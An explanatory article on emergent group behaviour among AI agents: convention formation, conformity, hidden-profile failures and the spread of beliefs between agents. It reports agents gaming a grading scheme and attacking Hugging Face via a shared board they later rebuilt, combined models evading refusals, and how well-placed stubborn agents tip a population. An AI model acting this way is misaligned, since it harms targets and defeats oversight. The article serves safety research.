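# Emergent collective behaviour in multi-agent AI systems and its safety risks

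## What multi-agent AI systems are and when group behaviour counts as emergent

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions or messages affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. A company may build one on purpose, as a team of agents that writes software or screens job applicants. Others form when many people send their own agents into the same shops, code repositories and forums. Safety researchers study these systems because a group of agents can do things that nobody told any agent to do and that never show up in tests of a single agent. The usual name for this is emergent collective behaviour. The idea is far older than AI. Physicists apply it to superconductivity, biologists to the bridges that ants build, and social scientists to norms that develop in a community without anyone setting them.

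Developers have mostly tested AI models one at a time, which made sense while a model answered one person's question and stopped. In *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction*, De Domenico (2026) argues that understanding how agents interact will matter as much as improving what each can do alone.

### Agents and their contexts

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. A developer turns the model into an agent by giving it a goal, tools (such as a web browser or a payment account) and memory, and by letting it act over many steps without anyone approving each one. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that it is not always clear which systems qualify. They use "principal" for the person or organisation on whose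 behalf an agent acts.

At each step the model works from its context, which is the text available to it at that moment. This consists of its instructions, the record of its earlier steps, results from its tools and any messages from other agents. Two agents running on the same model can behave differently if only one has the customer's email in its context. Information passes from one context to the other only through a channel, such as a message, a file that both can open or a price that both can see.

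Because of this separation, an agent that receives the message "all tests passed" may be unable to check whether they did. *MESA* (2026), a paper on securing the channels between agents, points out that a system's layout determines what information each agent has and whether it can independently verify an incoming message. A copy of an agent on a voting panel can usually redo the work, but a specialist further down a production line often cannot because it has different tools and files.

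### How agents come to meet

In a designed team, a developer assigns the agents' roles and sets the rules for how they communicate. For example, one agent plans, another writes code, and a third reviews it. Software frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let the developer specify in advance which agent passes work to which. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, separates research on such teams from research on agents in open-ended environments. Researchers studying teams ask how well agents perform within a given structure, while those studying open-ended environments ask what structure the agents' local interactions produce.

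Agents also interact through a shared market or codebase. These agents usually have different principals and may never exchange a message, but each one's actions change the prices or code that the others encounter. Hammond and colleagues describe a harmless case from 2011 in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million.

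Agents can also meet without anyone planning it. They come across one another on a forum or shared computer system and start exchanging messages or files, as happened several times in 2026.

In all these settings, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions that govern this exchange: who can address whom, which outputs are visible and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all at once, what they remember, and which tools they share. People choose nearly all of these conditions and can therefore change them.

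Agents already often work in shared environments. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed 225.8 million public code changes and proposed changes on the code-sharing site GitHub to coding agents as of 1 December 2026, up from Amplifying's figure of 136.1 million on 28 August. The total is rough because the units differ between agents, but any of those changes may end up in the context of the next agent to open the same project. In a November 2025 survey by MIT Sloan and Boston Consulting Group, cited in MIT News' *Q&A* (2026), 35 percent of businesses had deployed agents and another 44 percent planned to. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are writing common protocols so that their agents can communicate.

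### Network shapes

A system's topology, or network shape, is the pattern of who can send what to whom. In a star, a central agent hands work to the others and collects their answers, and the outer agents exchange no messages with each other. In a chain, each agent sees only the output of the one before it. In a fully connected group, every agent reads every other agent's output in each round. On an open platform, agents post to a common pool and read from it, so a message can reach agents its sender has never dealt with, and the platform's ranking affects which messages each agent sees. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists such a "shared message pool" among the typical structures for language-model agents.

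Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, measured how much planted answers affect later ones in several of these network shapes. Five copies of one model answered the same yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers then replaced selected agents' answers with yes for every man and no for every woman, justified by a crude stereotype. They ran each network with and without the planted answers and counted how many later answers changed.

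With Qwen3-8B, one of the more easily swayed models, corrupting the central agent in a star network changed about 27 percent of the outer agents' answers. Corrupting one, two or three of the outer agents changed almost none of the central agent's final answers, and corrupting all four changed about 13.5 percent. In a chain, corrupting the first agent changed about a quarter of the next agent's answers. In the fully connected group, answers barely changed until the researchers had corrupted four of the five agents. A likely reason is that an agent in that group sees a bad answer alongside several good ones, whereas an agent in a chain has no other answer to compare it with.

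In a ring, which is a chain whose last agent reports back to the first, a plant immediately before the final decision changed about 14 percent of answers, while a plant one place earlier changed 28 percent. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the deciding agent can recognise blunt prejudice when it arrives directly but has more trouble once a neighbour has paraphrased it. Not every model followed the plant. In chains, Gemma-4-26B changed many answers, but mostly away from the stereotype. The experiment covers small groups of identical agents that all had the same facts, so it is weak evidence of how a large mixed network would behave. A diagram of the network shows which messages are possible, and *MESA* distinguishes these from the messages on which the final output depends.

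### A working test for emergence

A group's behaviour counts as emergent if it is visible in the group, nobody specified it, and it vanishes or shrinks when the agents run alone. Hammond and colleagues define the term similarly and distinguish emergence from "mere accumulations". For example, if a thousand agents each translate one page, the thousand translated pages are an accumulation, because each agent could have produced its page alone.

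A small example shows the difference. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose the town has 20 restaurants with 10 tables each, and 100 households want to eat out on Friday. If every household books one table, half the tables fill and everybody eats. If every household instead has an assistant, each might follow a sensible rule: hold one table at every restaurant that has one free, let the family choose on the night, then cancel the rest. The ten fastest assistants take all 200 tables, and the other ninety find nothing. At eight o'clock, ten tables have diners and 190 are empty after late cancellations.

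Testing one assistant alone would have revealed no problem, because it holds 20 tables, leaves 180 for everyone else and pleases its family. Each assistant adds 20 bookings, but the number of families shut out does not add up in the same way, since one assistant shuts out nobody and a hundred shut out ninety families. No assistant malfunctioned or sent a message to another. They interacted only through a shared stock of tables. A family that misses out can sensibly have its assistant book earlier the next week, but this makes the competition for tables worse.

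People fall into the same trap. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes Fishbanks, a game that John Sterman of MIT ran with human teams for over thirty years. In the game, six fishing companies share an ocean. Each company makes more profit with more boats, but the fish population recovers slowly.

Real cases are harder to judge than the restaurants. A fair test compares interacting agents with the same number of agents working separately for the same length of time, and reports do not always make clear whether this was done. The newsletter The Agentic Engineer (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, against 21 for isolated agents. Interaction accounts for the gap if both groups had the same number of agents and the same amount of time, but otherwise some of the gap comes from those differences.

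Whether anyone specified the behaviour can also be a matter of degree. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues that combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that accepts them. Together the models produced vulnerable code 43 percent of the time, while each alone did so less than 3 percent of the time. The attacker had designed the division of labour, so this is better described as a planned combination than as emergence. It is still alarming, and it is one reason why a group can be unsafe even if every agent in it passes a safety test individually.

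Interaction does not guarantee emergence. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 25 agents each controlled a patch of 20 by 20 pixels on a common canvas. All the agents could see the whole canvas and were told to do something together. The researchers hoped they would form shared shapes, as people do in the same exercise, but each agent made its own small, elaborate picture.

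Emergence also doesn't require a group mind or any purpose. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) calls emergence "cheap" and cites the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by four fixed rules. Small shapes called gliders travel across the grid, although no rule describes movement. In AI, "emergence" also has a separate meaning, unrelated to groups: abilities that appear in large models but not in smaller ones.

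Some researchers want a stricter criterion than a comparison of group and individual. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two agents $X_1$ and $X_2$ and an outcome $Y$, they split the total into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{redundant}+\text{unique}_1+\text{unique}_2+\text{synergistic}$$

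Redundant information is available from either agent, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. Imagine two agents that each toss a coin, and a lamp that lights when the coins match. Either coin alone tells an observer nothing about the lamp, while both together settle it, so all the information is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas call a system emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome that matters. For larger groups they give a practical score:

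$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t+\ell})-\sum_{k} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+\ell})$$

Here $V$ is some measure of the whole group, such as its total error, and $\ell$ is a time lag. The score is positive when the group's present state predicts its future better than the sum of its members' separate predictions.

Riedl tried this on groups of ten agents that had to propose numbers adding up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or one another's guesses, and the only feedback they got was "too high" or "too low". The scores were above zero, so the groups were emergent in the strict sense, but they performed better only when the agents both worked towards the same target and settled into different roles.

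The strict criterion has a gap that matters for safety work. Identical agents acting in lockstep carry redundant information, which lowers the score, sometimes below zero even when synergy is present. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on a population that came to agree on a meaningless choice without instruction or reward. The three-part test counts that agreement as emergent, but the score might miss it once the agents have settled. A group settling on the wrong answer is one of the outcomes safety researchers most want to catch, so the looser three-part test is more useful to them, provided that someone has run the agents separately.

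### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

The most widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems, from Hammond and colleagues, sorts them by whether the agents' goals coincide and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. In one experiment, researchers trained one driving model on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

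Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ. The term is broader here than in ordinary speech, covering any outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. The restaurant scramble is an example, because the other ninety families could have eaten too without changing where the ten lucky families ate. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high.

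The seven risk factors are conditions that make these failures more likely:

| Risk factor | What it means |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant to a joint decision that another does not. |
| Network effects | A small change in the members or their links changes how the whole network behaves. |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour agents with harmful traits. |
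| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or they use binding commitments as threats. |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has. |
| Multi-agent security | Many connected agents give attackers methods and targets that a single agent does not. |

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. The failure modes also depend on agents having goals in a meaningful sense, and some researchers doubt that agents do in the simulations that supply much of the evidence. *Same Method, Different Task* argues that cooperation and defection exist only where an agent could gain by acting against the group, and that language-model agents in social simulations have nothing at stake. This is a fair objection to reading too much into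 a simulated village, but it applies less to agents that buy, sell or book for competing principals, because the principals do have something at stake.

The classification also predates most of the evidence. When the classification appeared in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Emergent agency was the only risk factor whose chapter had no case study of its own.

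## How AI agents reach agreement, including on wrong answers

Agreement is one of the few emergent behaviours that researchers have measured closely since Hammond and colleagues drew up their classification. It is easy to study because a very simple game can produce it. But a group can agree on a wrong answer as firmly as on a right one.

### The naming game

The naming game models how a group comes to share a word when nobody is in charge. Each player keeps a list of words for the same object, and every list starts empty. Two players meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer. The speaker says a word from its list, or makes one up if the list is empty. If the hearer's list contains that word, both players delete all their other words. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the word.

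Suppose Ana's list holds "dax" and "wug", and Ben's holds only "wug". If Ana says "wug", both keep only that word. If she says "dax", Ben adds it to his list. Early meetings mostly fail, so the lists grow. But a word on many lists succeeds more often, and each success removes all other words from both agents' lists, until only one word remains in the group.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted the game for language models. Each group had 24 agents running on the same model. At every step, two randomly paired agents each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's pick. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent was told to maximise its own points and shown its last five interactions, but was not told that it belonged to a group.

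With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter within 15 rounds of 24 interactions each. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

The agents' agreement is not very surprising. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that researchers already knew rewarding matches produces conventions, so the experiment cannot show where an AI system's norms come from. The letters the agents settled on were more surprising.

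### A group preference that single agents lack

Some letters won far more often than others, partly because individual agents were biased. When the full alphabet was available, groups always settled on A, which a single agent already picks most of the time. But groups also favoured particular letters when single agents had no measurable preference.

To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The choice was still even after one interaction, but M's share had risen to 56 percent by the third.

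The model responded differently to mirror-image histories. When an agent had failed to match twice and its last partner had chosen M, it picked M next 85 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, so that the last partner had chosen Q, it picked Q only 45 percent of the time. M therefore appeared in more successful matches, which gave other agents more reason to pick it. A version of the model without the usual fine-tuning on instructions also developed a group preference, so the fine-tuning is not the cause.

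A test of one agent with no history would miss all this, but Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) showed in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that a more thorough test of one agent would detect it. They used eleven pairs of words that touch on stereotypes, such as "her" and "his", and recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible five-step memory. They then used those probabilities to simulate populations of thousands of agents.

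Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, reversed a few, and created others where single agents were neutral. Single agents had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his" whichever of the four models they ran on, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more Llama agents tended towards "gay".

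Larger groups were also more predictable. With GPT-4o and the word pair "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 percent in the smallest population shown to 100 percent in the largest. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so the model's slight bias toward one word determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

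*In Search of Machine Normativity* concludes that a result that comes out the same way every time is not really a norm, because a norm could have been otherwise. But this predictability is useful in practice, because if a large group's choice is certain, a developer with the stored probabilities can work it out before deploying anything.

### Critical mass

Once a group has agreed on a letter, it tends to keep it. To measure how firmly, Flint Ashery and colleagues introduced committed agents, which gave the rival letter regardless of what their partners did. The critical mass is the share of committed agents needed to make the rest switch. An ordinary agent records each mismatch with a committed agent as a failure in its short memory, and enough failures make it switch.

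The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 to 67 percent with Llama 2, and a group's favoured letter was harder to displace than its rival. Llama 3.1 groups that began on the weaker letter abandoned it even without committed agents. The figure of about 25 percent from experiments with people is a poor guide to agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could estimate a critical mass for only seven of twelve models, and none of the seven estimates fell between 21 and 25 percent.

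These experiments paired agents at random, which rarely happens in a real system. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) ran the game on fixed networks, but with only 16 agents. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated up to 100,000 agents, using the stored probabilities from Flint and colleagues.

In populations of 10,000 agents, the measured critical mass depended on where the committed agents were placed. In a network where a few agents have many links and most have few, the median critical mass was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random and 35 percent when they had the fewest links. An attacker who chooses positions well therefore needs far fewer agents than one who places them at random. The attack requires only ordinary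 agents that never change their answer, without any hacking or malicious text.

Overturning a group's favoured word often took a smaller share of the agents in sparse networks than in groups where everyone could meet. Among Phi-4 agents, it took 29 percent in a fully connected group but 13 percent when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama agents, the share rose from 24 to 31 percent. In rare cases, the network also changed which word the agents settled on. GPT-4o agents choosing between "tall" and "short" almost always settled on "tall" when everyone could meet and "short" when each had four neighbours.

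A safety test that mixes agents at random can therefore overstate how robust a group is. The exact percentages matter less because the agents had a five-step memory and chose between only two words, and the four models tested are now well behind the best.

### The majority-pull model

Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time and earn points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed the points and the agents' memory in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, the study of up to 1,000 agents that Öz reported on.

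Half the agents started with option k and half with option z. The program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their current options, and asked it which option to support. It repeated this until each agent had chosen about ten times on average. The researchers kept swapping the two labels at random to cancel out any bias a model had toward one letter.

Let $m$ be the average opinion, which runs from −1 (everyone supports z) to 1 (everyone supports k). If 55 agents out of 100 support k, then $m=(55-45)/100=0.1$. For nearly every model, the chance that an agent picked k followed one curve:

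$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(bm)+1\right]$$

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and leaves small numbers almost unchanged. The number $b$ is the strength of the pull towards the majority. At $b=0$ an agent is equally likely to choose either side, and at a very high $b$ it almost always joins the larger one. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

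If all the agents chose again at the same moment, the new average would be the share picking k minus the share picking z, which works out as:

$$m_{\text{next}}=\tanh(b\,m)$$

When the average $m$ starts at 0.1 and $b=1.5$, it climbs to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.32, and settles near 0.86, with about 93 of 100 agents on the same side. With $b=0.8$, it shrinks to 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, and the small majority gradually disappears. Near zero, each step multiplies the average by roughly $b$, so a small majority grows if $b$ is above 1 and shrinks if $b$ is below 1. Agents in the experiment chose one at a time, so the real average changes more gradually than in this calculation, but it settles at the same values.

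Full agreement takes a stronger pull. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2b}$, so the expected number of dissenters among $N$ agents is about $Ne^{-2b}$. This falls below one only when $b$ exceeds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents. With $b=2$, about 18 of the 1,000 would disagree with the rest at any moment, and the group would practically never reach full agreement.

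De Marzo and colleagues also found that the pull usually weakens as a group grows. The models could count the opinions in a long list about as well as in a short one, so poor counting does not explain the weakening. Meanwhile, the pull needed for full agreement rises with group size, and the point where the two meet is the largest group that can be expected to agree fully. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size in the study.

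In groups of 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to go against narrow majorities, so AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* slightly oversimplifies when it states that all ten models tended to follow the majority.

More capable models generally reached agreement in larger groups, which suggests that today's models might do so in even larger ones, although the experiment did not include them. Reaching agreement is also much less than cooperating. As Öz notes, cooperation would require agents to divide up tasks and to resist the majority when it is wrong, and the experiment tested neither.

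### Groups that get stuck

Most real choices are not between k and z. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of agents pairs of opinions on which the models have leanings, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They added a term $h$ for the leaning:

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[b(m+h)]+1\right\}$$

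A group can now get stuck on the opinion its members would not choose from an even start. In one example, $b=1.5$ and the agents lean mildly towards the first opinion ($h=0.1$), but 95 out of 100 start with the second, so $m=-0.9$. The average moves to −0.83, −0.80 and −0.78, and stops near −0.75. A modestly stronger leaning of $h=0.2$ is enough for the group to recover. The average then moves to −0.78, −0.70 and −0.64, and is above zero by the tenth step.

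In experiments, the opinion a group of AI agents settled on sometimes depended on how many agents held it at the start. When agents running on Gemma 3 27B were evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved to the first. When 90 percent started on the second, virtually every group stayed there. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running on the same model always returned to renewables. Based on the researchers' fitted equation, groups could get stuck on an opinion in more than 60 percent of 100 opinion pairs for Gemma, 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for ChatGPT.

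Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, waited until the group had changed sides on the gender question, and then removed the stubborn agents. No agent remembered what had happened, but the group kept its new position because each agent saw the new majority and joined it. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced no lasting change.

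The paper warns that small numbers of hostile agents can tip a group, but 35 stubborn agents among 85 is not a small number. It also calls a group "misaligned" when the group departs from the opinion it would reach from an even start, but on a contested political question that is not the same as being wrong.

### Decisive facts split among agents

Sometimes a group of agents has all the facts needed to find the right answer, but no single agent does. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. To set one up, they give every member of a group the facts that favour a bad option, divide the facts that favour the good one among the members, and don't tell anyone that their information differs.

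Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose among three places to go. All four have read that West City has well-supplied hotels across a bridge, East Town has shelter and volunteers at the end of a tunnel, and North Hill has a school with little privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. North Hill looks like the worst choice.

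Each agent also has one fact of its own. The four facts are that the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a huge fire is blocking the truck. No single fact is alarming enough to settle the choice, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, while North Hill can still be reached by its driveway.

Across 15 models, groups whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts. Larger groups did worse. People also struggled on the three tasks used to compare them with GPT-4.1. Their accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent after it, while people who had every fact reached 60.4 percent. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent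 when it had every fact. Discussion therefore closed about half the gap between initial and full-information accuracy for people, and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1.

Some more recent models still have the problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test in which four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Each model went through 400 episodes. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents picked the better option about 85 percent of the time, while groups using the other models did so between 17 and 36 percent of the time. A single agent given all the facts picked the better option nearly every time.

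Random guessing between two options would be right half the time. Most of these groups did worse because the facts their members had in common pointed firmly to the wrong option, and the members discussed those facts more than others. A user who saw only the final vote would see a clear majority and no sign that information was missing.

### A lying source

Anthropic also tested the opposite danger. One agent, the listener, had to make 10 to 15 decisions about things it could not see, such as which of two routes was faster. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might lie, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

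Anthropic compared each model with two simple strategies, one that averages all the scouts' reports and one that stops using a scout's reports once they have conflicted with those of two others. As the dishonest scout lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent correct, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62 percent.

Making an agent more sceptical in general helps it on one test and hurts it on the other. Suppose four agents are choosing a house. Three report that the roof is sound and one says it leaks. An agent that discounts lone reports will ignore the leak, which is right if the agent reporting it is lying. Now suppose all four have read that the house is cheap and sunny, and one has also read that a motorway will run past the garden. An agent that discounts lone reports will ignore the motorway too, though that fact should decide the choice. An agent that believes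 every lone report will take the motorway into account, but a single liar can make it choose any house.

The two lone voices differ because the claim about the roof contradicts other agents' reports about the same roof, while the claim about the motorway contradicts only the conclusion the agents were heading for. An agent could therefore be suspicious of a source whose facts conflict with other reports, but still consider new facts that only count against the consensus. This fails if a liar invents a motorway that nobody can check. The agent then needs a record of who has been reliable, or a way to look at the plans itself. People rely on reputation, courts and peer review to decide whom to trust in a given case, as Anthropic points out, but agents mostly lack equivalents.

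Trust is also only part of the problem when facts are split among agents. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a decisive fact once one of them mentioned it, but more often it never came up, because agents did not consider that others might have read something different. Making agents more trusting does not help if nobody mentions the fact. In the same study, giving the discussion a simple structure substantially improved results.

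### Majorities and experts

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups in which a member had already stated the right answer, whereas agents in the split-evidence tests often lacked the decisive fact. In one experiment, ten agents judged a false news story. Seven searched quickly and gave weight to famous outlets and high view counts, three checked the story carefully, and another agent summed up. After five rounds, that agent declared the story true in six of ten runs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the majority from that of the view counts, because the view counts always supported the majority's position.

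Another experiment does separate them. A moderator had to choose a fix for an overheating phone. Engineers had traced the problem to a software bug, while analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow down the processor. When the moderator started on the engineers' side but faced seven analysts and three engineers, it switched to the analysts' wrong answer in every run. When it started on the analysts' side and faced seven engineers, it switched to the engineers' answer in 75 percent of runs. The moderator usually followed the majority whether it was right or wrong, so conformity sometimes corrected a mistake, though the experiment had few runs.

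Status had an even stronger effect than numbers. Five agents in a chain handled a medical case. The second proposed the correct treatment under clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a senior doctor with strong prejudices, proposed a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the doctor's standing wasn't mentioned. It was wrong in all ten when Huang and colleagues told the last two agents that the doctor was highly experienced, even though they also noted that authorities can be wrong.

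One of those last two agents was an auditor instructed to check only for problems such as allergies and dosing errors, which partly explains why it didn't reopen the diagnosis. But the summarising agent had no such limit and had access to the correct plan, and a single sentence about experience still outweighed the guidelines.

### When agreement is useful

Agreement is valuable in itself when agents must all make the same choice but any choice will do. For example, a team of coding agents needs one date format, and it hardly matters which. Following the majority lets agents agree with little effort and without a leader, and it makes each agent's behaviour easier for the others to predict.

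When some answers are better than others, the reliability of an agreement depends on the judgements behind it. Suppose five agents are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated. If they vote before seeing one another's answers, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If four of them copy the first, the vote is unanimous and looks more convincing, but it is right only 70 percent of the time. Five copies of one model seldom reach 84 percent even if they do not communicate, because they tend to make the same choices.

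## How ideas and misbehaviour spread from agent to agent

When one agent copies another's answer, a third can copy it from the second, so the answer may reach agents that never interacted with its source. Habits, instructions and excuses for breaking a rule can spread the same way.

### From one context to the next

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked the spread of ideas through teams of six coding agents. They instructed one agent to hold a belief, such as a deep love of whales, and pass it on. Its only tool was direct messaging. The other five agents had ordinary programming tasks, a shared workspace and a private memory file each.

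In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the first agent sent the others messages about whale culture and asked what the subject meant to them. They replied by relating it to their own work, and the first agent then proposed a project to separate whale calls from shipping noise. Agents that had started with no interest in whales sent one another specifications for the project and wrote code for translating whale clicks. They also planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email. At the end, the researchers running the experiment announced that the agents' contexts were about to be wiped, and several agents saved notes on the project to memory. An agent reading such notes later could easily mistake the whale project for part of its job.

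Whether an agent adopts an idea depends partly on who else backs it. *Agents Catching Agents* (2026) measured this by planting wrong answers among agents answering medical questions. One peer asserting a wrong answer changed the agent's answer in none of 20 cases, while two peers asserting the same wrong answer changed it in 15 of 40. The agents saw only their peers' answers, without any argument. They adopted a wrong answer in 42 of 100 cases when it was stated confidently and in 14 when it was hedged. A claim is therefore more likely to spread if it loses its "probably" when agents repeat it. Telling agents that they were free to disagree cut adoption to about a fifth.

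Agents can pass on a justification along with the choice it supports. In an experiment from *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), researchers added a neutral document before a chain of agents chose among candidates. The first agent strongly favoured the youngest candidate and cited the document as its reason. Later agents treated that reasoning as confirmation and favoured that candidate even more strongly.

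### Messages and traces

A direct message enters only the recipient's context, and it disappears when that context is cleared unless the recipient has saved it. A trace is anything an agent leaves where others will find it, such as a file, a code comment or a forum post. It can influence agents that did not exist when its author wrote it.

In 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and used a message board that one of them had set up. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) recounts that an early agent posted its discoveries and a wrong interpretation of how its task was graded, and later agents accepted the interpretation. One agent found the board about ten hours after it began.

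Traces are also hard to remove. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI cleared the board without realising what it was, and that the agents later set it up again. Some agents gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue the attack. But Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have mainly encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway.

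### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. For agents, it is the average number of further agents that adopt an item from one adopter:

$$R=\text{contacts per round}\times\text{chance of adoption}\times\text{rounds active}$$

Suppose an agent that has adopted a false claim contacts six new agents per round for two rounds, and each contacted agent has a 10 percent chance of adopting the claim. Each adopter then passes the claim on to an average of $R=6\times0.1\times2=1.2$ others. Ten adopters produce about twelve more, those twelve produce about fourteen, and the claim can spread widely.

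A single adopter starts a large outbreak only about a third of the time, because spread can end early by chance. The probability that all twelve of the first agent's attempts fail is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28 percent, and the first few agents it converts may fail as well.

If the outbreak does take hold, it still won't reach everyone. Contacts are increasingly wasted on agents that already hold the claim, and once a sixth of the agents have adopted it, each new adopter converts fewer than one other on average. In a large population where any agent can meet any other, the final share of adopters, $z$, satisfies

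$$z=1-e^{-Rz}$$

The term $e^{-Rz}$ is the probability that an agent is never converted. With $R=1.2$, the solution is $z \approx 0.31$, so about 31 percent of the agents end up adopting the claim.

A filter that stops 30 percent of transfers lowers the reproduction number $R$ to $1.2\times0.7=0.84$, and the claim dies out after reaching about six agents on average, including the first. The filter ends the outbreak even though it misses most transfers, because it only has to bring $R$ below 1. If $R$ had started at 3, a filter would have had to stop more than two thirds of transfers.

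Traces raise $R$ by keeping an item active for longer. If the false claim sits in a shared file that six new agents open in each of ten rounds, $R$ is 6, even if its author stopped after the first round.

Highly connected agents also raise the reproduction number disproportionately. In a population of 100 agents where 90 have two contacts each and ten have 42 each, the average is still six, but 70 percent of all links lead to one of the ten. A claim passed along a random link therefore reaches an agent with 30 contacts on average, and the reproduction number is almost 6 instead of 1.2. The 30 percent filter would no longer be enough to stop the claim, but protecting only the ten well-connected agents would, because the others have too few contacts to keep it spreading.

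In real agent networks, a few agents can be far better connected than the rest. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) studied 90,704 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. They placed 93.5 percent of the agents in a barely active periphery and only 78 in the three best-connected groups.

### Where the comparison with epidemics fails

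Early research on how ideas and misbehaviour spread between agents dealt mostly with deliberate attacks. Lee and Tiwari (2024) described malicious instructions that copy themselves across connected agents like a computer virus. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated an attacker taking over one agent in a team and studied the trade-off between security and collaboration. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead studied persuasion through ordinary messages, where the receiving agent has more control over the outcome than a person exposed to a virus does.

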